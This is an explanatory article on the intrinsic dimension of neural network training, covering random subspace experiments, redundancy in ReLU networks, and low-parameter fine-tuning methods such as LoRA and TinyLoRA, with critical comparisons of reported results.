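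However, a bowl seems to be a poor guide to a real network's threshold. Cheng and colleagues also measured the curvature around the trained weights of the small fully connected and convolutional networks from their subspace experiments, and calculated thresholds for bowls with those curvatures. For the fully connected network, the bowl's threshold was 1,478, above the 939 or 1,195 dimensions that training needed. For the convolutional network, it was 431, far below the 3,072 or 6,144 needed. The comparison is rough because the criteria for success differed.

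### Repeated runs and burn-in

Larsen and colleagues tested the theory on three convolutional networks. Conv-2 has two convolutional layers and 20,500 to 25,600 weights, Conv-3 has three convolutional layers and 61,500 to 66,500 weights, and ResNet20 has about 272,000 weights. The datasets included MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

They ran random subspace training several times at each d (10 times for Conv-2, 5 for Conv-3 and 3 for ResNet20) and recorded the best result of each run. The success rate for a given target is the share of runs that reached it. They defined the threshold as the smallest d at which at least 9 of the 10 runs succeeded for Conv-2, 4 of the 5 for Conv-3 and 2 of the 3 for ResNet20. Unlike d90, this threshold is a curve that depends on the target.

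In all three networks, the success rate changed sharply from 0 to 1 as d increased, and higher targets had higher thresholds. The evidence for sharpness is best for Conv-2, since the other two networks had only three runs each, too few to reliably distinguish a sharp change from a gradual one. Training lasted only three to five passes through the data, so these thresholds are for targets that a network can reach quickly.

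The theory predicts that the threshold is lower when the starting point is closer to the low-loss set. To test this, Larsen and colleagues first trained all the weights for 4, 8 or 16 steps, which they call burn-in, and then drew a random subspace through the resulting weights. Each step used 128 images, so 16 steps on MNIST used only about 3% of the training data. At high target accuracies, burn-in generally lowered the threshold, and more steps lowered it further. Conv-3 on MNIST was an exception, with no apparent benefit.

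These trends fit the theory but do not test the formula. Nobody has a practical way to calculate the Gaussian width of a real network's low-loss set, so Larsen and colleagues use the formula to infer the width from the measured threshold. They also assume, without measuring, that burn-in brings the weights closer to the low-loss set. Burn-in might help partly by moving the weights to a region where the optimizer works better.

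Another experiment suggests that the geometry around a single solution explains much of the threshold. Larsen and colleagues fully trained Conv-2 and built an approximation of it whose outputs change linearly as the weights move away from the trained solution. The approximate network's loss has only one valley. They then repeated the subspace runs on both networks from the original starting weights, and the thresholds were fairly similar on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. This approximation may do better than modeling the loss as a bowl because it simplifies only the network and keeps the actual loss function.

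### Lottery subspaces

Burn-in uses the training data to choose a better starting point but leaves the directions random. Larsen and colleagues also tried using training to choose the directions. They trained the whole network, recorded its path through weight space, and used principal component analysis to find the d directions that captured most of the path. They then went back to the starting weights and trained only along those directions. With these "lottery subspaces", 20 to 60 dimensions were enough to match the full network's accuracy, depending on the dataset and architecture.

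A lottery subspace is built from a training path that has already reached the low-loss set, so it does not have to hit that set by chance, as a random subspace does. Even a single direction is enough if it runs from the starting weights to the trained ones, because that line contains a solution. Finding a solution in a 20-dimensional lottery subspace therefore does not show that the task has only 20 constraints, because most of the search was already done when the directions were chosen. The directions also take up more storage. For a network of 20,500 weights, 20 of them require 410,000 numbers, whereas a computer can regenerate random directions from a seed.

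Lottery tickets are small parts of a network that can be trained to full accuracy on their own. To find one, researchers train the network, delete a fraction of the weights, starting with the smallest, reset the others to their values from early in training, and repeat. Like choosing a random subspace, deleting weights restricts training to a subspace, but this one is aligned with the weight axes. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found evidence that a round of deletion succeeds when the new subspace crosses the low-error region around the current solution. It also found that a flatter error landscape allows more deletion per round, as expected if flat directions make the region look larger.

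Using training to choose the axes of a subspace does not always work better than choosing random directions. Larsen and colleagues found that lottery tickets did no better than random subspaces of the same dimension, except for Conv-2 on CIFAR-10. They could compare the two only up to 4,096 dimensions, because large random matrices require too many computing resources.

### Interpreting the threshold

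In the problem of the ten sums, the threshold equals the number of constraints. For a network, it measures how large the low-loss set looks from the starting weights. These two quantities agree when the landscape divides clearly into steep and flat directions and the target is lenient enough that the flat ones don't matter, as with the target of 5 above. With a stricter target, the threshold for the same landscape can be many times larger.

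The intrinsic dimension of 750 for digit recognition therefore depends on how the starting weights are drawn, as well as on the network and the target accuracy. Sixteen steps of burn-in can lower it even when the network, data and target stay the same, and pretraining is like a much longer burn-in. Comparing two datasets is still reasonable if the starting weights come from the same distribution and the targets are comparable.

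Averaging over many random starts reduces the dependence on any particular one. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) does this when it applies Gordon's theorem to a network's inputs to estimate the effective dimension of the sets of inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. However, such an average would not give the threshold after burn-in, because it describes only random starts.

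### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem guarantees a hit above the threshold only for sets that are convex on the sphere. For other sets, it guarantees only that the subspace hits the convex hull, which is the set with its gaps and dents filled in. If the set consists of two small patches far apart, the hull includes the strip between them, and a subspace can cross the strip without touching either patch. Low-loss sets have gaps like this because swapping hidden units produces separate copies of a solution. The formula D − w(P)² can therefore put the threshold too low.

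Cheng and colleagues point out that the theorem still gives a weaker guarantee when applied to a convex piece of the low-loss set within a single valley. The other valleys can only increase the chance of finding a solution. The resulting threshold may be higher than necessary, but above it a random subspace very probably contains a solution.

Gordon's theorem on when a random subspace misses a set does not require the set to be convex, so finding solutions in random subspaces is good evidence that the low-loss set looks large. If half of all 750-dimensional subspaces contain a solution for the digit classifier, the squared width must be at least 193,000, or 97% of D, even with the loose constants in Gordon's inequality. The inference also holds if the optimizer sometimes misses a solution, because that can only make successes rarer.

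However, missed solutions raise the measured threshold, and the lottery subspaces of Larsen and colleagues show that Adam does miss some. Each lottery subspace contains all the smaller ones from the same run, so the best available accuracy cannot fall as d increases. The accuracy Adam reached did fall in several cases, so it must have missed solutions in the larger subspaces. Random subspaces drawn separately for each d do not allow this check, so similar failures could have raised their thresholds unnoticed.

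## Testing whether the number belongs to the task or to spare parameters

A d90 of 750 could reflect the difficulty of recognizing digits, the network's architecture, or its number of weights. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part of the experiment and measuring d90 again.

### Larger networks

If d90 were a fixed share of the parameter count, a network with ten times as many weights would need ten times as many random directions. Li and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 fully connected networks, which had one to five hidden layers of 50, 100, 200 or 400 units each. The largest network had 959,610 weights, 24.1 times as many as the smallest, but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33, and much of that may be noise. In the toy equation D = d + s, nearly all of the extra weights counted toward s. So the number of weights can't explain the d90 of 750, at least within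 this range.

These figures use the same threshold, 90% accuracy, for every network. When the threshold was instead 90% of each network's own baseline, the factor was 1.42, because the larger networks had slightly better baselines.

The choice of baseline mattered much more on CIFAR-10, where the parameter count varied by a factor of 12. d90 varied by a factor of 5.0 when each network was measured against its own baseline, but by only 1.52 when all of them had the same target of 50% accuracy. Most of the apparent effect of size came from holding the larger networks to a higher target.

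Shoaib and Li got a very different result with ALIGNN, one of their crystal networks. When they widened it in two steps, from about 86,000 weights to 1.06 million, the threshold dimension also grew about twelvefold. It stayed at roughly the same share of D, so the extra weights did not simply add redundancy.

The two studies may disagree partly because they set different standards. Shoaib and Li used a separate baseline for each network size and allowed the prediction error to rise by only 10%. Under the 90% rule, a digit classifier with 98% accuracy can drop to about 88%, a roughly sixfold rise in error. A strict target can make many nearly flat directions count towards the threshold, and a larger network may have more of them. Measuring ALIGNN against a looser target shared by all three sizes would test this explanation. The evidence so far covers only one task and three sizes, but it shows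 that d90 doesn't always stay constant as networks grow.

### Shuffled pixels and random labels

Another approach is to keep the network and destroy some of the structure in the data. Li and colleagues chose one random rearrangement of the 784 pixels and applied it to every MNIST image. This loses no information, since anyone who knows the rearrangement can undo it, but it scatters pixels that were neighbours.

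The fully connected network still had a d90 of 750, as expected, because its random starting weights treat all pixels alike and the order of the inputs makes no difference. For LeNet, the small convolutional network, d90 rose from 290 to 1,400, although a table in the paper's appendix gives 650. Either value supports the conclusion that LeNet benefits from the local structure of images, but only 1,400 would make it worse than the fully connected network without that structure. LeNet's original d90 of 290 therefore depends on how well the architecture suits the data.

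Randomizing the labels destroys their relationship to the images but leaves the images unchanged. Since this raises d90 from about 750 to 190,000, the low-dimensional structure of the images can't fully explain the lower value.

Li and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with smaller training sets:

| Training images | d90 | Dimensions per label |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 190,000 | 3.8 |
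| 25,000 | 130,000 | 5.2 |
| 5,000 | 90,000 | 18.0 |

They suggest that the network memorizes a larger set more efficiently because it reuses the same machinery for many labels, though they say the best interpretation is not yet clear. However, the number of dimensions added per extra label does not fall as the set grows. It is 2 between 5,000 and 25,000 images, and 2.4 between 25,000 and 50,000. The values look more like a fixed requirement of about 80,000 dimensions plus a little over two per label, though three measurements are too few to be sure.

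Even the random-label results don't match a simple count of constraints. The network has ten outputs, so fixing every output for 5,000 images takes 50,000 equations, and getting 90% of the labels right should take fewer. If the solutions formed a flat set, 50,000 random directions would be enough. The network needed 90,000, presumably because the solution set is curved or training missed some solutions.

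Li and colleagues expected d90 to level off as a dataset with true labels grows, because new examples of a rule the network already follows add few new conditions. Shoaib and Li's results partly support this. To predict a crystal's formation energy, ALIGNN needed about 20% of D and DimeNet++ about 60–70%, whether they were trained on the full dataset, a quarter of it or a tenth. The share also changed little for resistance to compression, but it changed more for the band gap. More data also improves the baselines, which complicates all three comparisons.

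### Taking a convolutional network apart

LeNet differs from a fully connected network in two main ways. Each unit in its convolutional layers receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the same weights apply to every patch. Li and colleagues built versions of LeNet without one or both of these features and measured how many dimensions each needed to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST and 45% on CIFAR-10.

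| Small patches | Shared weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 290 | 1,000 |
| Yes | No | 600 | 2,750 |
| No | Yes | 425 | 2,500 |
| No | No | 2,000 | 35,000 |

Removing one feature raised the threshold by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. Removing both raised it by a factor of 7 on MNIST and 35 on CIFAR-10, so either feature alone provides much of the benefit. Both are assumptions about images that the designer builds in, and without them more of the solution has to come from training. The versions also have different numbers of weights, so the comparison does not isolate these features perfectly.

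The last row also shows a limit of the experiment with 20 networks. This fully connected version of LeNet needed 2,000 dimensions to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, while those 20 needed about 750. Its layers have as many units as those of the original LeNet, with thousands in the first, while the others have at most 400 per layer. On CIFAR-10 it needed 35,000 dimensions, compared with 5,000 to 8,000 for the other fully connected networks, which had a higher target. Li and colleagues warn against assuming that every fully connected network has a d90 of around 750 on MNIST.

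### Networks that are small from the start

Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small fully connected networks in the ordinary way. These usually needed more weights than random subspace training needed dimensions, but the comparison is unfair because every unit in the first hidden layer needs a weight for each of the 784 pixels. Even a network with a single hidden layer of two units has 1,600 weights, so none of the 1,000 networks could have had as few as 750, the number of dimensions that random subspace training needed, however easy the task. Random subspace training avoids this problem because each of its adjustable numbers changes all the weights together.

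Small convolutional networks do not have this problem either, and some performed nearly as well as subspace training. For these networks, d90 may be close to the number of weights that a well-designed small network needs. Li and colleagues treat d90 as an upper bound on the minimum description length, the least information that specifies a good solution, so a better choice of architecture or directions might need fewer numbers.

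### Where the spare dimensions come from

The network with two hidden layers of 200 units has 199,210 weights and a d90 of about 750, which leaves 198,460 spare dimensions. Some of them come from changes that can never affect the network's answers:

- Rescaling the hidden units accounts for 400 dimensions.
- Adding the same amount to all ten outputs never changes which one is largest. The 200 weights and one bias going into each output can therefore all shift together, for another 201 dimensions.
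- In the MNIST training set, 67 of the 784 pixels are blank in every image. Each has a weight to all 200 units of the first layer, for 13,400 dimensions.

The total is about 14,000, or 7% of the spare dimensions.

Other exact redundancies depend on the particular weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, study how many independent changes to a network's function are possible through small changes to its weights. They show that this number is always below the parameter count and varies across weight space. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which it can fall below what rescaling alone would imply:

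- A unit never becomes active, so small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two connected units are never active at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later layer erases distinctions that earlier layers made, along with the influence of the weights behind them.
- The activations of a layer lie in a flat subspace. Each unit in the next layer can then change its weights in the directions perpendicular to that subspace without changing its output.

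These hidden symmetries are common in some small random networks. In tests of networks with 15 inputs and 15 units in each hidden layer, 66% of those with four layers of weights had the highest possible functional dimension, compared with 5% of those with six.

Inactive units probably can't account for most of the redundancy in the digit classifier. Even if half of the first hidden layer never became active, this would add only about 92,000 spare dimensions, half of what remains.

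Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, measured the exact redundancy of networks trained on MNIST. Their networks had three equally wide hidden layers and up to 82,205 weights. For a batch of inputs, they calculated how each output responds to a small change in each weight and put the results in a matrix. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent weight directions that affect the outputs on those inputs.

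When the inputs were random noise, the rank was nearly always the highest possible, which is the number of weights minus one for each hidden unit, so rescaling was almost the only exact redundancy. On real digits the rank was lower, and the gap from the maximum grew as the networks grew wider. The 6,000 training images, with ten outputs each, limit the rank to 60,000, which is below the maximum for the widest networks. But the rank also levelled off on 20,000 test images, for which this limit is far higher.

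This redundancy depends on the data, much as d90 does. In a network with 25,720 weights, the rank on the training images fell during training. The rank approached the maximum when Bona-Pellissier and colleagues added strong noise to the images, partly because noise fills in the blank pixels. It also rose when they replaced some labels with random ones, most clearly in wider networks.

Exact redundancy is still far from enough to explain why d90 is so small. In networks with up to about 21,000 weights, the rank on real digits was not far below the maximum, so most weight directions had some effect on the outputs. Yet the smallest network of Li and colleagues had 39,760 weights and a d90 in the hundreds. Changes along most of its spare dimensions must therefore alter the outputs without pushing the accuracy below 90%.

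Many of these directions are probably in the first layer, which holds 157,000 of the 199,210 weights in the network with two hidden layers. Neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so the images vary much more in some directions than in others, and not at all in the blank pixels. If 100 of the 784 directions contained all the variation needed for 90% accuracy, each of the 200 units in the first layer would have 684 directions in which its weights hardly mattered, for a total of 136,800.

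### Copies in wide layers

Redundancy can also build up among the units of a layer during training. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) silenced all but a random group of units in the last hidden layer of trained networks and tested the networks without retraining. The networks kept almost 100% accuracy on the training examples with about 50 of 512 units for telling odd digits from even ones, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10, and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100.

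A linear formula could also predict the whole layer's activity very accurately from a group of this size, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the layer contains several groups that carry the same information with independent noise, and that widening it adds more groups. Many outgoing weights are therefore redundant too. If 50 units are enough to reconstruct all 512, many different combinations of units can produce the same output, so changing that output's weights along about 460 directions hardly affects it.

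The representations had intrinsic dimensions of only 2, 12 and 14 for the three tasks, much smaller than the group sizes. The intrinsic dimension is therefore only a lower limit on the number of units needed, and an arbitrary pair of units may not be enough for a representation of dimension 2.

The copies still help, because averaging over them reduces the noise. Beyond the minimum group size, quadrupling the number of units roughly halved the gap between the network's test error and that of an ensemble of 20 networks.

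Wide networks formed such groups only when they were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, until they made no errors on the training examples. A network trained on ImageNet with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer still misclassified about 8% of its training images and showed no sign of the groups. If the rest of a network was too narrow to fit the training data, widening only the last layer did not make that layer redundant.

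### Does width only help the search?

Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025), in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, argue that a network's large width mainly helps in finding a solution during training, and that the solution itself needs far fewer dimensions. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on a classification task and froze them. They then multiplied the final activations by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter vector, and trained a linear classifier on it.

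The tests used ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT (a vision transformer) and BERT (a language model). ImageNet-100 contains 100 of ImageNet's classes. In MNLI, a model must determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Network and task | Original width | Accuracy | Reduced width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 2,048 | 82.40% | 128 | 80.19% |
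| ViT on ImageNet-100 | 768 | 94.02% | 64 | 93.28% |
| BERT on MNLI | 768 | 83.74% | 64 | 83.64% |

The losses are small, although ResNet-50's loss of 2.21 points is more than the roughly 1% stated in the paper's summary. Principal component analysis gave 81.21% for ResNet-50 at the same width, so about half of the loss came from choosing the directions at random. The experiments used a single random seed, so very small differences between methods may be noise.

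A linear classifier with three classes makes its decision from at most two directions of the activations, and one with 100 classes uses at most 99. Projecting onto exactly those directions would not change its decisions, however complicated the rest of the representation is, so some small set of directions is enough for these tasks, as expected. The new finding is that randomly chosen directions also work well, even with only 64 of them for 100 classes. Tasks with many more possible outputs, such as predicting the next word, may need a much wider representation, as Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov acknowledge.

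These experiments also do not rule out that width helps the finished network as well as the search. All the earlier layers kept their full width, and each of the 64 or 128 numbers is a weighted sum of all the original activations. The reduced representation can therefore still benefit from averaging over noisy copies, which made the finished network more accurate in Doimo and colleagues' experiments.

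A direct test would train some narrow networks on the original labels and others to reproduce a wide network's compressed activations. If only the second group matched the wide network's performance, that would be good evidence that width had mainly helped training find a solution. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov propose training small networks on compressed activations but leave it for future work.

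## Measuring how few parameters fine-tuning needs

Most measurements of this kind on language models start from a pretrained model instead of random weights. Pretraining trains a model on a very large body of text, usually to predict missing or upcoming words. Fine-tuning then trains the model further for a particular task. Random subspace training works the same way from pretrained weights, but d90 then measures only what the task requires beyond what the model has already learned.

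A few hundred numbers are enough to describe a fine-tuned model only to someone who also has the pretrained weights, so the small count does not mean the model itself is simple. Like burn-in, pretraining presumably brings the weights closer to good solutions.

### RoBERTa with 207 numbers

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied random subspace training to BERT and RoBERTa, language models that learn by filling in hidden words. They used two yes-or-no tasks, in which the model decides whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP has about 363,000.

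RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, so a dense random matrix with 1,000 columns would take up 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used the Fastfood projection. For each model and task, they tried 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, with four learning rates. The final layer, which turns activations into an answer, started with random weights, but its weights could also change only within the subspace, so d counts every trained parameter.

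They also tried a second method that lets training put more of the change into some layers than others. For a model with m layers, it uses m of the d numbers as scales, one per layer, and projects the other d − m as usual:

weights of layer i = pretrained weights + λᵢ × (random projection)ᵢ

Because the scale λᵢ multiplies the projected numbers, the weights that training can reach no longer form a flat subspace, though they still form a set of at most d dimensions. The two methods gave these values of d90:

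| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer-scaled | QQP, plain | QQP, layer-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The lowest value, 207, is less than a millionth of RoBERTa-Large's parameter count. Anyone who already has the pretrained model can store the fine-tuned version in less than a kilobyte.

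However, the 90% rule is lenient when there are only two possible answers. About 67% of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" gives about 67% accuracy. In QQP, about 63% of the pairs are not duplicates, so always answering "no" gives about 63%. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 90% on both tasks, the threshold is 81%. On MRPC, a subspace run then has to recover only 14 of the 23 points that fine-tuning gains over constant guessing, or about 60%. On QQP, it has to recover 18 of 27 points, or two-thirds. Recovering 90% of the gain on MRPC would require an accuracy of almost 88%, and probably many more than 207 dimensions, since accuracy rises slowly with d as it approaches that of ordinary fine-tuning.

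### More pretraining and larger models

To see how pretraining affects d90, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and used the layer-scaled method to measure d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. d90 fell steadily, although pretraining did not use the data for these tasks. The baseline for each measurement was ordinary fine-tuning of the model at that stage, so d90 fell even though the targets presumably became harder.

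Harder tasks consistently had higher intrinsic dimensions. Fine-tuning on ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool language models, required more dimensions than fine-tuning to decide whether a review is positive.

Larger pretrained models also tended to have a lower d90. Aghajanyan and colleagues found this on MRPC across eight families of models, and report the same trend on other datasets. They lacked the resources to pretrain one kind of model at many sizes, so the models differ in training method as well as size. Still, the trend contrasts with the digit classifiers trained from scratch, whose d90 barely changed as they grew. A likely reason is that larger language models have learned more before fine-tuning, so they have less left to learn.

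Aghajanyan and colleagues also used low dimensions to derive upper limits on how much worse a model does on new examples than on its training data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) later did the same for models trained with reinforcement learning.

### Choosing directions with LoRA and TinyLoRA

A random direction in weight space ignores the fact that most of a language model's weights belong to matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to fine-tune large models that makes use of this structure. It freezes a weight matrix W, with p rows and q columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

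W′ = W + BA

Here B has p rows and r columns, A has r rows and q columns, and training adjusts only A and B. The number r is the rank of the update. With r = 1, the update responds to a single pattern in the inputs and adds a single pattern to the outputs. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, such an update has 8,000 trained parameters instead of 16 million. Both patterns are learned during training rather than chosen at random.

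The number of LoRA parameters overstates the dimension of the set of updates they can produce, because different parameter settings can give the same update. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged. At full rank, a square matrix with p² weights has 2p² LoRA parameters.

LoRA still needs about 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion weights, even at rank 1. A smaller variant, LoRA-XS, takes its directions from the pretrained matrix itself. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, each turning one input pattern into one output pattern with a certain strength. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest pieces. The columns of V hold their input patterns, the columns of U their output patterns, and the diagonal matrix Σ their strengths. The update is

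W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

and training adjusts only R, which has r rows and r columns. It learns how to recombine patterns that are already prominent in W.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrink this further with a method they call TinyLoRA. They replace R with a weighted sum of u fixed random matrices:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Training adjusts only the weights v₁ to vᵤ in this sum. Several matrices in the model can share these weights, so the whole model can have as few as one trained weight. Morris and colleagues generally kept the two strongest pieces of each matrix, because keeping more made the results worse.

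TinyLoRA combines chosen and random directions. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) shows that it searches a subspace of the space LoRA-XS can reach. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion weights, has 196 matrices to adapt. With two pieces per matrix, LoRA-XS has 196 × 4 = 784 parameters, and the pretrained weights determine the 784-dimensional space it searches. If all the matrices share the same v, TinyLoRA searches a random subspace of that space.

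TinyLoRA fixes its directions before seeing any of the task's data, so its success with 13 parameters is more informative than success in a lottery subspace of 20 dimensions. But the 13 is not comparable with RoBERTa's 207, which counts random directions in the whole weight space. TinyLoRA's result shows only that a few directions are enough if they come from a suitable set.

### Thirteen parameters

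Morris and colleagues tested TinyLoRA mainly on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with about 7,500 for training. They compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word. In reinforcement learning, it writes several solutions to each problem, a program rewards those with the right final answer, and training makes the better solutions in each group more likely.

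Reinforcement learning with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from a reported 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the two methods differ in how much a model has to learn. A worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is correct, such as word choice, and supervised training gives every word equal weight. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. Features that make answers correct consistently correlate with the reward, while the effects of irrelevant ones average out over many attempts.

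This explanation is plausible, but the methods also differ in who wrote the solutions. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own text, while the supervised solutions may be in an unfamiliar style. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. The contrast also appears without small adapters. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) trained all the weights and then kept only the strongest rank-1 part of the change. This preserved almost all the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning, but preserving the gains from supervised training took more directions.

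The results also depended on the model. Meta's Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and reached 85% with about 500. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models generally need about a tenth as many parameters as Llama for the same performance. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer parameters to come close to their best performance, which agrees with the earlier trend on MRPC.

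### How good was the model before training?

The importance of the 13-parameter result depends heavily on the starting accuracy, and Morris and colleagues report two GSM8K accuracies for the same model before training. One is 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. The other, in a table covering six tests, is 88.2%, which makes the gain only 3.6 points. The lower figure might be a mix-up, since the same table gives exactly 76.0% for the smaller 3B model. The prompts or scoring could also have differed. In another of their experiments, training raised the 3B model's accuracy by more than 10 points to 70%, so it must have started below 60%.

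The higher starting point makes the 90% rule uninformative. Training all the weights gives 91.7% in the table, so the threshold is 82.5%. The model already exceeds this before fine-tuning, so d90 is zero. For a strong pretrained model, the share of the improvement that a small update recovers is a more useful measure. Morris and colleagues report this for the average over the six tests, where 196 parameters recover 87% of the improvement.

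Even this measure needs a reliable starting point. The table below compares their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentages, with those of Kulkarni and colleagues for the same untrained model.

| Test | Untrained, Morris and colleagues | 13 parameters, Morris and colleagues | All weights, Morris and colleagues | Untrained, Kulkarni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
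| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| Minerva | 25.7 | 27.1 | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Olympiad | 30.1 | 36.3 | 40.4 | 36.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 51.4 |

The two averages for the untrained model differ by 11 points, more than the 10 points that training 13 parameters seems to add. Morris and colleagues took their values for the untrained and fully trained models from an earlier study and measured the 13-parameter model themselves, so part of the apparent gain may come from differences in testing. The comparison between papers is rough because they used different prompts and scoring, but it is still a good reason not to say that 13 parameters taught a model to reason.

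### Ten models and a second optimizer

Kulkarni and colleagues ran TinyLoRA on ten models from four families. They made all the matrices in a model share the same trained numbers and set the learning rate by a fixed rule, so they did not exactly replicate Morris and colleagues' experiments.

They also compared reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimization, which is practical only when there are very few parameters. It needs no gradients. It tries a setting of the parameters, records how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of all the scores so far to choose the next setting. Using two very different optimizers makes failed runs easier to interpret, because if both fail, it is more likely that there was little improvement to find.

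The table shows how reinforcement learning with 16 parameters changed accuracy on GSM8K. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word. Sampling picks each word at random according to its probability, and the sampling score is an average over four attempts.

| Model | Sampled, before | Change | Greedy, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.9% | +12.7 | 88.0% | +0.5 |
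| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.4% | +18.4 | 68.8% | +7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.9% | +0.1 | 91.7% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.5% | +2.8 | 43.9% | +0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5% | −0.3 | 22.4% | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1.5% | −0.3 | 2.7% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 18.2% | +3.6 | 28.7% | +4.7 |

Only Qwen models that had not been tuned to follow instructions showed large gains. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the original 13-parameter result, did not improve. With four or fewer parameters, reinforcement learning changed the accuracy of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and MATH-500, and Bayesian optimization did about as well.

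Llama and Mistral did have room to improve, since an ordinary LoRA of rank 32, with tens of millions of parameters, raised their greedy accuracy on GSM8K by about 19 points. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the useful directions for these models apparently lie outside TinyLoRA's random subspace. The training problems, which came from a harder collection called MATH, were another obstacle. Llama solved only about 3% of them at first, and in about 90% of its groups of four attempts, all four got the same reward, which left no differences for reinforcement learning to learn from. But LoRA improved both models a great deal despite the same obstacle, so the difficulty of the problems can't be the whole explanation.

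The finding that fine-tuning can work with a dozen parameters or fewer has therefore not held up well outside Qwen. A few hundred may still be enough for other models, since instruction-tuned Llama models did improve with that many in experiments by Morris and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning sometimes missed good solutions for Qwen. With two trainable parameters, it raised the sampled accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 by 2.2 points, while Bayesian optimization raised it by 7.1 points in the same subspaces. As with networks trained from scratch, the number of parameters that seems necessary depends on the optimizer.

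### Reasoning chains that need smaller updates

The number of parameters fine-tuning needs also depends on the kind of answer the model has to learn. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, kept the model and problems fixed and changed only the worked solutions. They wrote solutions to the GSM8K problems in 14 styles and fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 4B on each style with supervised training, using LoRA adapters of 30 sizes. Their "intrinsic dimension" is the number of parameters in the smallest adapter that reached 63% accuracy on the training problems. They used the same target for every style because a target set at 90% of each style's own best result would have been easy for poor styles to reach.

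Overall accuracy here is an average over the GSM8K test problems and five harder or altered versions. These are six of the 14 styles:

| Style of solution | Smallest adapter (millions of parameters) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A program, which a computer then runs | 1.49 | 46.2% |
| Unrestricted reasoning by a larger Gemma model | 2.05 | 42.0% |
| One or two sentences | 3.92 | 32.6% |
| Very short, mostly equations | 533 | 22.1% |
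| One or two sentences plus eight irrelevant steps | 1,969 | 11.7% |
| The answer alone | 5,246 | 7.2% |

Styles that needed smaller adapters gave higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the 14 styles. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings match perfectly.) Solution length predicted accuracy much less well, with a correlation of 0.31. For the 1B version of the model, the correlation between adapter size and accuracy was 0.75.

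The numbers in the table are adapter sizes, which can exceed the true dimension, as the last row shows. That adapter has 5.2 billion parameters, but the model it adjusts has only 4 billion weights, and a set of weight settings can't have more dimensions than there are weights. The excess arises because LoRA double counts at high rank. Prasad and colleagues treat adapter size as an upper bound and rely on the order of the styles rather than the absolute values.

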